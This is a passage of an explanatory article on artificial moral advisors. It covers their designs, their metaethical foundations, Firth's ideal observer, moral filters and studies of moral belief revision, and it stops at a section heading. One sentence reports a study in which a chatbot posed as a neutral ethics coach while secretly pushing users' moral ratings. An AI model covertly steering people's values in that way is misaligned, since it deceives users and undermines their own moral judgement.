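# Artificial moral advisors: the main models, their subjectivist and realist foundations, and their limits

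## What an artificial moral advisor is, and the metaethics it raises

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person decide what is morally right but leaves the decision to them. Philosophers began to propose such systems in the mid-2010s. The proposals differ mainly in where the standard of right and wrong comes from, so the subject draws on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, what would make them true and how anyone could know them.

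Suppose an office worker, Mara, notices that a colleague has been claiming taxi fares he never paid. The sums are small, perhaps £300 over a year. The firm's rules require her to report it, and he would probably lose his job. A stated-values advisor uses the moral criteria Mara has already entered as the ones she wants to live by. If she ranks honesty and lawfulness above loyalty, it will recommend reporting him. A personalised advisor infers her values from her messages, past choices or other data. If these show that she gives friends a chance to put things right, it might advise her to talk to him first. An outside-standard advisor applies a moral standard that does not come from Mara, such as a professional code or utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall), so it would give anyone in her position the same answer. A Socratic advisor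 asks questions instead of making a recommendation. It might ask whether she would report a stranger for the same sum, or whether she has checked that the claims are false.

Mara makes the decision in all four cases, which distinguishes an advisor from an artificial moral agent. A writer on AIhub, a website about AI research, describes artificial moral agents as systems that can make ethical decisions without human intervention, and gives the example of a driverless car that decides what to do when it cannot avoid harming someone. An accounting program that spotted the taxi claims, judged them wrong and called the police would be an agent in this sense. Both terms are abbreviated to "AMA" in the literature, which can cause confusion.

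Most of the designs exist only on paper. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, called all the proposals speculative and knew of no tool developed specifically to make its users morally better. People can put moral questions to ChatGPT and other products built on large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text to generate replies to written prompts), but Berber notes that nobody designed those products for the purpose. There are narrow precursors, such as a smartphone app from the Humane Eating Project in the United States, which Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) discuss in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. The app finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food, which gives users the facts they need to act on a moral commitment they already hold.

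### From moral enhancement to moral AI

The idea of an artificial moral advisor came out of an older argument about moral enhancement, which Berber defines as any intervention meant to improve a person's moral capacities. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had argued that human moral psychology evolved for life in small, close-knit groups and is poorly suited to dealing with global warming and weapons of mass destruction. People can care a great deal about one nearby victim and hardly at all about thousands far away. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, calls these failings together the Moral Lag Problem. Because education and law work slowly, some philosophers turned to biological methods, including the hormone oxytocin, drugs that act on serotonin, direct intervention in the brain, and even genetic manipulation.

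Critics objected that such treatments would threaten freedom, and asked who gets to say what counts as an improvement. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow argues that calling a drug's effects "moral enhancement" presupposes one contested account of what it is to act morally. On that account, he adds, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could also make people more moral.

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a "moral AI" in response to the objection that people cannot agree on a single account of right action. They argued that such disagreement would be a problem for some biomedical interventions, but not for software tailored to each user. The software would let people keep their different values and help them overcome psychological limitations that stop them from living by those values.

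As Klincewicz describes it, the design has four parts. One monitors the user's surroundings for morally relevant information, another alerts the user to situations that call for a moral decision, a third gives advice, and the last observes what the user does. The advice starts from a list of values, among them autonomy, benevolence, not harming others, fairness, legality, environmental protection and keeping promises. The user gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. For each available act, the software then estimates how far the act upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 (fully upholds) to –1 (fully compromises), and adjusts these figures by the weights. The simplest way to do that is a weighted sum:

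score of an act = (weight of value 1 × effect on value 1) + (weight of value 2 × effect on value 2) + …

Suppose Mara gives not harming others a weight of 1, legality a weight of 0.5, and everything else 0. In this example, with invented figures, reporting her colleague fully upholds legality (1) but does some harm (–0.4), while keeping quiet fully violates legality (–1) but spares him (0.2). Reporting scores –0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 and keeping quiet scores 0.2 – 0.5 = –0.3, so the advice is to report. If she lowers the weight of legality to 0.2, reporting scores –0.2 and keeping quiet scores 0, so the advice changes to keeping quiet, although nothing about the fraud has changed. Mara set the weights, but someone or something else decided that a lost job counts as –0.4 on the scale of harm, and that is partly a moral judgement too.

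The system would also learn from Mara's conduct. If she repeatedly acted as though legality mattered more than fairness, it would shift her settings to match. It would also warn her when her physical state might be affecting her judgement. Savulescu and Maslen mention evidence that sleep deprivation and high testosterone make people more likely to favour the utilitarian option, so a tired user's judgement may not reflect her more lasting principles. They call their proposal weak moral AI, which gathers and processes data to assist a human decision and does not need a mind, whereas a strong moral AI would itself reason about morality at a human level.

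Giubilini and Savulescu trace human moral failure to several sources. People overlook or misread information, as when fear of an outcome makes it seem more probable than it is. They depart from their own principles without noticing, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians. And sometimes they judge well but fail to act accordingly. An advisor can plausibly help with missing information and inconsistency. It can do far less about weakness of will, since Mara may know exactly what she thinks she ought to do and still not do it.

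### Exhaustive and auxiliary enhancement

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, sort the proposals using a distinction borrowed from earlier work between exhaustive enhancement, in which the machine works out what is right and people do as it says, and auxiliary enhancement, in which the machine assists and the person decides. The clearest exhaustive proposal comes from Eric Dietrich, who argued in 2001 that machines will be so morally superior to humans that humanity ought to choose extinction and hand the planet over to them, though hardly anyone else has gone that far.

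Volkman and Gabriels's main argument against exhaustive enhancement is that people would need some independent grasp of the right answers to moral questions to know whether a machine gives them. If people stop exercising their own moral judgement, they lose the only standard by which they could catch the machine's mistakes. The argument seems only to postpone the difficulty if people's judgement is bad to begin with, but it does give a reason to keep people practising moral judgement.

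An artificial moral advisor is by definition an aid to a person's own moral decisions, but someone who follows every recommendation without thinking has handed those decisions over, whatever the designers intended. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because someone or something else made it. Berber borrows a related distinction from Liu, Moore and colleagues' *Artificial Moral Advisors* between "narrow" enhancement, which points users to the right decision, and "broad" enhancement, which improves their character. A device could do very well at the narrow task without improving its user's moral reasoning, which she would have to rely on if the device broke down.

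### What would make a moral claim true

Suppose Mara has noticed something odd about her team's expenses but, when her manager asks, says she hasn't. A friend later tells her, "Lying to your manager was wrong." Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make that sentence true.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. On their view, the friend's sentence is true if the lie really was wrong, and it would stay true even if Mara, her friend and everyone else came to approve of the lie. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare moral theories with scientific ones, since both are attempts to describe their subject correctly and can fail.

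Anti-realists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, they divide into noncognitivists, error theorists and non-objectivists. Expressivists, the best-known noncognitivists, hold that when the friend calls the lie wrong, she is expressing an attitude, roughly as if she had winced at it, rather than describing the lie. In the simplest version of the view, her sentence is neither true nor false. This explains why moral judgements tend to move people to act and why some moral disputes continue after people agree on all the other facts. The view's best-known difficulty, which Frank and Klincewicz set out, concerns sentences such as "If lying to her was wrong, then lying to him was wrong." Someone who says this expresses no disapproval of either lie, yet "wrong" seems to have its usual meaning. More recent expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and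 Allan Gibbard, have tried to account for the objective sound of moral talk without adding moral facts to the world.

Error theorists accept that the friend is trying to state a fact, but they think there are no such facts. Her sentence is therefore false, as is every other claim that an act is right or wrong.

Non-objectivists think that some moral claims are true and that minds make them true. Subjectivists say that a person's attitudes make them true. In the crudest version, the friend's sentence is true if the friend disapproves of the lie. But then Mara, if she approves of it, can truly say that it was not wrong, and the two of them have not contradicted each other. A more careful subjectivist appeals to the attitudes a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. On this view Mara can be mistaken, because she may approve of her lie only because she does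 not know that the manager went on to blame somebody else for the missing money.

For a relativist, the sentence is true or false only relative to the framework of a culture, a group or a person. The lie may be wrong by the standards of Mara's profession but right by those of a workplace where people cover for each other. A relativist can still think that some frameworks are better than others, as Giubilini and Savulescu point out, citing the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who holds both views.

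According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017), constructivists hold that no moral facts exist independently of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions of choice. On this view, lying to the manager was wrong if people choosing rules to live by under those conditions would reject any rule that allowed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* gives John Rawls's theory of justice as the famous example. Rawls imagined free and equal citizens who settle the terms of their cooperation without knowing who they are or what they most care about. Constructivists disagree about how much such a procedure can establish. Kantians think that anyone who reasons about action is already committed to certain moral rules, while Humeans build morality out of attitudes that people happen to have.

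These disputes affect what a designer could hope to build. If realism is true, Frank and Klincewicz suggest, an AI might serve as a "moral microscope" that detects moral properties too faint for human judgement. An anti-realist will reject the comparison, because they think there are no mind-independent moral properties to detect. On either view, a machine could simulate how people form moral judgements, much as a weather model simulates the weather.

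The microscope is hard to calibrate, however, because nobody can look at the moral facts directly. If it reports that Mara should confess, people could, according to Frank and Klincewicz, only test that answer against their other values, principles and judgements about cases. Philosophers call the aim of this process reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. The method comes from Rawls and has two forms. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person makes her judgements and principles cohere within one moral outlook. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a utilitarian whose advisor tells him to give half his income to charity. He finds that too much, so he settles on a third and moderates his principle accordingly. In wide reflective equilibrium, he also weighs his outlook against its rivals, and he may decide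 that he cannot accept a theory that demands so much of him. Realists can treat reflective equilibrium as a method for finding moral facts, but many anti-realists can use it too, so it does not settle which of them is right.

### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth published a theory that much of the debate about artificial moral advisors refers back to. An act is right, in his account, if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The ideal observer is an imaginary judge, and Giubilini and Savulescu list six traits that define it:

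- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine and use all those facts at once.
- It is disinterested, so it does not favour any person or thing merely for being that particular one.
- It is dispassionate, which means that emotions do not sway it.
- It is consistent in its judgements.
- It is normal in every other respect, like an average human being.

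Firth requires the observer to know only non-ethical facts. If the observer also had to know which acts were right, Firth would be using rightness to explain rightness. For the same reason, the observer has to know all of these facts and not just the morally relevant ones, since picking out the relevant ones would require a moral view.

In Mara's case, the observer knows what she said, what her manager did next, what happened to the colleague, and how each of them felt about it. It considers all of this at once and has no stake in the outcome. According to the theory, Mara's lie was wrong if the observer would disapprove of it. The observer does not need to exist for this to be true, just as a glass can be fragile even if no one ever drops it.

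Firth's theory is hard to classify as realist or anti-realist. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's encyclopedia entry *Realism Moral* (2014) lists it among the proposals of naturalists, realists who identify moral properties with ordinary natural ones. Approval is a natural phenomenon, and whether a being of a given kind would feel it is a matter of fact. Yet the theory makes rightness depend on the reactions of a mind. That looks like a form of non-objectivism by the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, on which realists believe in moral facts that exist objectively. If subjectivism covers idealised attitudes as well as actual ones, Firth was a subjectivist. Richard Brandt, who wrote about the theory in the 1950s, called Firth's analysis "objectivist", but he also suggested the label "subjectivist" for any theory, like Firth's, on which a moral claim implies that somebody has, or would have, some attitude.

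The theory is hard to classify because people don't expect a theory to be both dispositional and absolute. It is dispositional because it defines rightness by how a mind would react. It is also absolute, which for Firth meant that moral statements contain no hidden reference to the speaker, such as "I like" or "I believe". When Mara says that the lie was permissible and her friend says that it was wrong, they are making opposite claims about the same observer, and at most one of them is correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the ground that it explains how people can genuinely disagree about morality even though moral truth depends on a mind. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing non-objectivism with relativism.

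Everyone gets the same answer only if all ideal observers would react alike, and Firth's list does not obviously guarantee that. Two observers could know every fact, favour nobody, and still differ over Mara's lie if normal human beings differ in how much they mind deception. Some critics also object that the theory is a poor guide in practice because no human being could be an ideal observer or work out how one would react. Others think that a judge without emotions lacks something essential to moral judgement. Volkman and Gabriels describe the theory as marginal in metaethics today. It is prominent in this debate mostly because of Giubilini and Savulescu, who modelled their advisor on Firth's observer but let the user supply the values.

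### Three separate questions

Writers on artificial moral advisors often fail to distinguish three questions. The first, what makes moral claims true, belongs to metaethics. The second, which acts are right, belongs to normative ethics, where utilitarians argue with followers of Kant. The third, whose values a device should use, is a question of design and, since products shape how people behave, of politics.

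An answer to one of these questions rarely determines the answer to another. Two realists can agree that there is a fact about whether Mara should report her colleague but disagree about what it is. A utilitarian can be a realist or an expressivist. A designer can let users set the values without believing those values make anything right. She may think there are moral facts but doubt that she knows them, or think adults should run their own moral lives even when they do it badly.

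Designers can let each user choose her own settings without holding that any settings would do. Giubilini and Savulescu, for example, base the advice on the user's values but also say that relativism is not defensible. Klincewicz thinks Savulescu and Maslen's design is too weak to improve anyone much, but argues on similar grounds that it is not relativist. Savulescu and Maslen are pluralists, who accept a range of values as legitimate, and a pluralist can also be a realist.

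An anti-realist can also build an advisor that refuses to help with theft. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that societies already enforce basic rules, such as tolerance and the protection of life, for practical and political reasons, and can do so without first settling the nature of morality.

Metaethics does affect what the advice means. "If these are your principles, you ought to report him" is a claim about how Mara's principles fit the facts of her case, and a realist, a subjectivist and even an error theorist could all accept it. The unconditional "You ought to report him" is a moral claim. Frank and Klincewicz argue that the aims of any project to build a machine that makes moral judgements depend heavily on prior metaethical commitments, and they seem to be right about unconditional advice. A designer who wants her software to give such advice needs some view of what would make it true,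 or at least of why Mara should believe it.

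## Advisors that apply the values a user states

A stated-values advisor only works out what follows from principles the user has entered, so it can avoid taking a view on what makes moral claims true. Giubilini and Savulescu give the fullest proposal of this kind. In their opening example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she does not know what it is made of or whether anyone recycles the contents of the nearest bin. She does not have time to find out, so she guesses and is often wrong. Her mistakes come from a lack of information rather than from her values, and software could give her that information in a second.

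Governments make similar mistakes on a larger scale. Giubilini and Savulescu point to outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s, which led to military quarantines. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria caused more illness and death but did not lead to such quarantines. Most people think it wrong to restrict liberty when other measures would work, yet they apply the principle unevenly because a sudden outbreak frightens them more than a familiar disease does.

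### How the advisor works

The design starts from an ordinary restaurant app, which takes in information about a city, turns it into a map, picks out the places that are close, cheap and good, and displays them. Giubilini and Savulescu propose to add moral criteria to the search. The process would then run roughly as follows:

1. The user enters moral criteria, which can be values, goals or principles, or answers questions that reveal them.
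2. The software gathers facts that bear on those criteria.
3. It models the available options and estimates what each would lead to.
4. It ranks the options by how well they fit the criteria.
5. It reports the best option, or the whole ranking, and the user decides what to do.

The advisor asks the questions in step 1 because most people have no moral theory to give it. It might offer a menu (animal welfare, fair trade, adequate pay for staff), remember what the user picks, and build up a set of rules for later decisions. Giubilini and Savulescu think the menu could also educate people by suggesting considerations they had overlooked. That seems right, but the menu also gives influence to whoever writes it, since a user may never think to add staff pay if it isn't listed.

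Step 3 can include calculating expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A strict utilitarian's advisor would use only that figure. Other users could have the advisor weigh it against other criteria, such as religious ones. People could also share the software with a partner or close friends, so that it could, for example, remind someone booking a table that her partner is vegetarian.

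Current language models can attempt parts of this. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) evaluates such models as moral assistants and includes instructions that divide the work in a similar way. In one set, the model must describe the consequences of each possible action in at most two sentences. In another, it is given a situation and a moral value, and must either reason from the value to a "precept", a general rule that applies to the situation, or report that the value is irrelevant.

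Giubilini and Savulescu say little about this step from value to rule. A user who enters "fairness" could mean equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards for effort, and the software cannot rank anything until the meaning is specified. If a language model supplies the definition, that definition may differ from the user's without her noticing.

### A worked example

Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula, so this example uses the weighted sum from the earlier discussion of Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI, with invented figures. Mara is choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. She cares most about animal welfare, then about what the staff earn, and a little about price.

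| Criterion | Mara's weight | Restaurant A | Restaurant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Workers' pay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Price | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A = (0.6 × 1.0) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.74

B = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1.0) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.64

The advisor recommends A. If Mara swaps the first two weights, so that pay counts for 0.6 and animal welfare for 0.3, A's score drops to 0.53 and B's rises to 0.79. The advisor then recommends B, although the restaurants haven't changed.

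Mara supplied the three criteria and their weights. The software looked up what each restaurant serves, pays and charges, turned those facts into scores, and did the arithmetic. Collecting the facts is the kind of help the woman with the cup needed, but turning them into scores can involve a moral judgement. Perhaps B serves free-range meat, and the 0.5 means that this is half as good for animals as serving no meat. A programmer who thought better of free-range farming might have put 0.7. With Mara's original weights, B would then score 0.76 and beat A because of a moral judgement that Mara never made.

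The formula also contains the moral assumption that a restaurant can make up for paying its staff badly by treating animals well. If Mara thinks nobody should eat at a place that underpays its staff, she needs a rule that excludes A before the advisor adds up the scores. A designer could deal with both problems by letting her inspect the scores and change the formula. But then she would have to do the hard thinking about free-range farming and kitchen wages that the advisor was supposed to spare her.

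### How much of Firth's ideal observer survives

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor keeps some of the six traits that define Firth's ideal observer and changes or drops others. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and holds them all in mind at once, so it needs no test of relevance. The advisor would process far more information than a person can, but not every fact, so it needs such a test to select what to collect. The user supplies the test, so Mara's advisor looks up farms and wages, which she mentioned, but not anything she forgot to mention.

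The advisor is disinterested by default, favouring nobody in particular, but a user can tell it to put her own interests first. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this and say that the advisor would then be performing a task that conflicts with definitions of morality that require impartiality. The advisor is also consistent, but only in the sense that the same criteria, facts and request always produce the same answer. A chatbot that varies its replies at random would not be consistent even in this sense. Giubilini and Savulescu drop the requirement that the observer be normal in all other respects, since a program is not like an average human being in any respect. They suggest that the person and the advisor together are "normal" in whatever the person does not delegate.

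The advisor also keeps the most disputed trait, being dispassionate. Some critics think moral judgement needs emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions are useful but unreliable. Fear and disgust are quick substitutes for calculation, and they draw attention to features of a situation before anyone has thought about it. But disgust also leads some people to condemn gay sex, although there is nothing morally relevant to object to. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that software could do both jobs with fewer such errors.

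Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the advisor could not do everything emotions do. On a view that goes back to David Hume, to judge an act right is to feel approval of it, and a program cannot feel approval on the user's behalf. People also need emotions to act on their judgements. Here Giubilini and Savulescu can offer only sensors in clothing or contact lenses that warn users when their bodily state might distort a decision, and training that teaches people to alter their own brain activity. They describe the results of this training as still debated.

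Beyond these trait-by-trait changes, the comparison with Firth is misleading because only the advisor's calculation is informed, impartial and calm. Firth's observer has those qualities so that its approval can be trusted to settle what is right. The advisor starts from whatever values Mara typed in, possibly in a hurry or after an argument. To apply Firth's conditions to those values as well, it would have to work out what Mara would care about if she were fully informed and impartial. That is a much harder task, and Giubilini and Savulescu do not ask the advisor to do it.

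### "If these are your principles"

Because the user supplies the standard, every recommendation is conditional, even when it isn't worded that way. "You ought to go to restaurant A" is short for "If these are your principles, you ought to go to restaurant A." A colleague who enters the opposite weights gets the opposite advice, and neither answer is wrong. The advisor's statements therefore contain the implicit reference to a person's own principles that Firth excluded, which is why Giubilini and Savulescu call the advisor relativist. They accept this departure from Firth because they want to respect users' autonomy as moral judges.

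"Relativist" may be too strong a word. The full conditional sentence is either true for both Mara and her colleague or false for both, because anyone can check whether A fits Mara's weights better than B does, and everyone should get the same result. A relativist about morality would also say that Mara's principles, or those of her group, make it true that she ought to go to A, but the advisor can work without that claim. Giubilini and Savulescu, who reject ethical relativism, call the design "quasi-relativistic" and describe a relativist advisor as "a practical first step towards non-relativism".

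In their view, an advisor has to start from the user's own moral code to engage her at all. It can then develop that code by showing her the full consequences of what she does and by suggesting other actions or values. More advanced versions could report what moral leaders chose in similar situations, and might eventually try to persuade her. But someone has to choose the moral leaders, and software that moves Mara towards better values needs a standard of "better" that did not come from her. These more advanced versions therefore belong to a different model, in which the advisor applies an outside standard.

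A conditional "ought" also leaves open whether the user should keep the goal or principle it depends on. "If you want to ruin your brother, you ought to tell his employer about his drinking" may be true, but someone who wants to ruin his brother ought to give up the plan. Mara can likewise respond to surprising advice by following it or by changing the principles that led to it. A pure stated-values advisor cannot determine which she should do, because it can judge her principles only by her other principles.

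### Saints, psychopaths and moral filters

Giubilini and Savulescu themselves raise the objection that the advisor would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They also admit that reflecting on its advice will make a user more moral only if the user already has some basic commitment to morality, which they think many people do not have.

Giubilini and Savulescu propose moral filters. The advisor would accept the widest possible range of criteria but would refuse, for example, to advise on killing or stealing, and a group of moral experts would help set the limits. Killing or stealing is occasionally permissible or even required, as when someone steals to save a person from starvation. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that such cases are very rare, and that a user who knows the advisor cannot help with them is no worse off than if she had no advisor. That answer seems reasonable, at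 least for killing.

The standard the experts are supposed to use is less clear. Giubilini and Savulescu defend the filters with the political argument already described, that societies enforce basic rules without first settling the nature of morality. On that view, the experts could simply write down what a liberal society demands of everyone.

This works against a would-be murderer, but it does not stop the man who wants to ruin his brother, because he is usually free to tell his brother's employer the truth. To stop him, the experts would need a rule against malice or against betraying confidences, and people disagree about when such a disclosure is wrong. It might be justified, for example, if the brother drives a school bus. A short list of prohibitions would still let a clever psychopath do many harmful things, while a long one would make the advisor apply the experts' morality instead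 of the user's.

An illiberal government could also use the political defence. A state that sees criticism of its leaders as a threat to public order could block advice on how to protest and say it was only helping people live together. Liu and colleagues warn that a state could use an advisor to keep its citizens' moral judgements in line with an approved profile. To explain why the liberal filter is acceptable and the authoritarian one is not, Giubilini and Savulescu would have to make the moral claim that liberal principles are better.

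Liu and colleagues argue more generally that any filter favours some moral principles over others, and that there is no settled agreement on which to favour. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights might be a starting point, but even widely accepted rules have exceptions. A filter against violence would hinder someone deciding whether to tackle an armed attacker. A filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. The second example is more damaging to Giubilini and Savulescu's defence that exceptions are rare, because it could arise whenever that user books a restaurant.

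Another question is whether anyone is qualified to set the filters. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, observe that people readily accept experts in most areas but find the idea of a moral expert controversial. Giubilini and Savulescu rely on an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks that professional ethicists are moral experts. Singer's example is a person wondering whether to eat meat. She would decide better if she knew how farmers raise and slaughter animals, how much the animals can suffer, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and if she then carefully combined those facts with "whatever moral views I hold", as Singer puts it. Someone could excel at this without having any special authority over which moral views to hold, but people who set filters decide which moral views the advisor will refuse to act on.

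Experts might also write complete sets of principles. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic advisor for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know what Catholic teaching requires in a particular case. They also imagine a utilitarian advisor that a utilitarian philosopher has helped to program. The user chooses a version, and the experts supply its content within the basic filters. This is convenient, but much of the standard no longer comes from the user, so a Catholic who follows the advice may be applying rules that she does not know and might reject if she did.

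Liu and colleagues think the user remains responsible after choosing a version. They recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he already has some idea what the priest will say, so by picking the priest he has partly picked the answer. He must then decide whether to follow the priest's advice. The same goes for someone who opens the utilitarian version because she suspects it will approve of what she wants to do.

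### Does surprising advice make people reflect?

The advisor will sometimes recommend things that its users find hard to accept, as with the utilitarian whose advisor told him to give away half his income. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a strength, because it pushes users towards reflective equilibrium between their principles and their judgements. They concede that users will assess the advice by the same criteria that produced it, but they expect the occasional surprise to force users to examine those criteria.

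Some experimental evidence supports them. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) studied a utilitarian principle that most people agree with: when lives are at stake, people should do whatever saves the greatest number. One group judged a case of taking a single patient's organs to save five others, which almost everyone considers wrong, while a control group judged other cases. In the first experiment, the transplant group agreed less with the principle than the control group did, both immediately and about six hours later. Only 67 of 195 participants came back for the second part, although those who dropped out had not given reliably different ratings at the start.

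Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, found much more resistance. Participants made a decision in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for it, against it, or both. Whatever they read, they were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, and they rated the reasons on their own side more highly. Reasons against the decision changed more minds than reasons for it, but the effect was small.

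A distinction drawn by Horne and colleagues may explain the difference. People tend to dismiss or distort outside evidence, but in the transplant case two of their own beliefs conflict. The advisor's recommendations resemble both cases, because they follow from the user's principles but come from a machine. Mara may take the conflict seriously if she can see how her own weights led to the answer, but if she sees only the answer, she can treat it as someone else's opinion. An advisor that shows how it reached its recommendation is therefore more likely to have the effect that Giubilini and Savulescu want, though neither experiment tested such an advisor.

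The transplant experiment raises another concern for Giubilini and Savulescu, because participants kept their intuition about the case and weakened the principle. That is a legitimate way to approach reflective equilibrium, and the principle may have been too crude to begin with. But one purpose of the advisor was to correct unreliable intuitions, and it won't do this for users who respond in the same way, since they will weaken their principles until these no longer conflict with their intuitions.

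Even when advice does change someone's view, she may not have reflected on it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice on a moral dilemma influenced participants' judgements whether or not it came with a supporting argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that was told to play a neutral ethics coach while secretly pushing people's ratings of an immoral act up if they were low and down if they were high. If the changes lasted, as the title indicates, then the persistence of a new view is weak evidence that the person reasoned her way to it, because the chatbot chose which way to push based on her initial rating rather than the merits of the case.

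Sustained study seems to do better. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 students taking an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 who were not. Over a semester, the philosophy students changed their views on controversies such as eating meat and immigration more than the others did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views the most, while greater reliance on deliberation was associated with greater confidence. The students were not randomly assigned to the course, but the two groups held similar views at the start. The result fits Giubilini and Savulescu's hope that a challenge to intuition can change minds, but it took months of reading and argument, and their advisor is meant for people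 with little time.

Liu and colleagues doubt that most users would reflect at all. The advisor cannot make them reflect, and they can ignore its advice or accept it without thought. They are also likely to accept advice that suits their existing views and reject the rest, so the advisor would mostly reinforce those views. If it learned from their choices, it might stop offering unwelcome advice, which is part of the wider problem of mirroring. Myers and Everett (2025) report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust advisors that give utilitarian advice, so users may find such advice especially easy to reject.

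### Entering, reconciling and updating values

A more basic objection from Liu and colleagues is that people may not have the kind of values the advisor needs. The design assumes that Mara has a fairly stable set of principles, which she can enter once but sometimes fails to follow because of bias or haste. In their view, psychological research suggests that people construct their moral preferences as needed, in response to the situation and the options available. How someone describes a harm, or whether it involves physical contact, can change whether people think it permissible. Mara is therefore never free of bias when she enters her "true" values, even when she first sets up the advisor.

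Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much people's answers vary by asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeating some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time when the choice was uncontroversial and about 12–14% of the time when it was controversial. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain these changes, since participants could go back and correct a choice and almost never did. Their answers were also less stable on the cases they found difficult.

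These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Liu and colleagues draw. Most answers stayed the same even in controversial cases, so people seem to have preferences that an advisor could record. But the answers were least reliable on the hard questions, where people would most want advice. Small changes in the weights can also reverse the recommendation. If Mara keeps price at 0.1 and gives animal welfare 0.55 and pay 0.35, restaurant A wins by 0.705 to 0.665. If on another day she gives animal welfare 0.5 and pay 0.4, B wins by 0.69 to 0.67. An honest advisor would tell her that the two restaurants are too close to rank.

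The values also have to be reconciled with each other. Liu and colleagues point out that moral values conflict every day, and that people cope partly by attending to one consideration and ignoring the rest. An advisor that covers every area of life cannot do that, so it would need explicit rules for every combination of principles and every exception. Some users may also want things that are psychologically incompatible. For example, people tend to assume that praise and blame follow the same rule, but they base blame largely on what someone caused and intended, and praise largely on the person's motives. A user who asked the advisor to help her apply one rule to both might find its advice unnatural.

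Liu and colleagues think a narrower advisor for doctors would be more realistic, because medicine already has trained ethicists, large amounts of data and a widely taught set of four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. But these principles can conflict, for example when a patient who may not be capable of deciding for himself refuses a treatment that would clearly help him. Giubilini and Savulescu cited IBM's Watson, a system that helped doctors reach diagnoses and choose treatments, as an example of what such technology could do. But according to Liu and colleagues, Watson made some unsafe recommendations for treating cancer, and it could not take account of what individual patients valued because it was designed only to maximise disease-free survival. IBM shelved the project in 2020.

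Finally, values change after the user has entered them, sometimes gradually and sometimes overnight. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone whose values change after she watches the video of George Floyd's murder. She could update her settings, but people rarely notice when their values shift, and she may already have acted on outdated advice. Liu and colleagues regard much of this variability as a useful response to new situations. Giubilini and Savulescu would probably call much of it inconsistency, which the advisor is meant to correct. Both descriptions must be true of some cases. Mara might start to care more about pay than about animals because she has learned how little kitchen staff earn, or because she is tired and restaurant B is closer. The advisor can't tell which from her old and new weights alone. It could ask her, but she may not know.

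## Advisors that infer a user's values from personal data

When Mara raises the weight she gives to staff pay, a personalised advisor could search her records for the reason. It might find that she had been reading about kitchen wages for months, or that she made the change at eleven at night after a long shift.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) set out a detailed proposal of this kind in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. Two of the five, Giubilini and Savulescu, had already designed stated-values advisors, which the group now criticises for treating a person's morality as fixed. They accept Liu and colleagues' point that people's values depend partly on context, and add that people often don't know what they value until they have to choose. An environmentalist whose family lives overseas may find out how much the environment and her family each matter to her only when she decides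 whether to fly home.

Philosophers disagree about whether people learn their own values by introspection or by inferring them from evidence, including their past choices, feelings and even daydreams. Close friends can use some of the same evidence, and they sometimes notice a pattern that the person has missed. Giubilini and colleagues need to claim only that inference sometimes works, not that introspection is useless, because software could then help people make these inferences.

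### From personal records to advice

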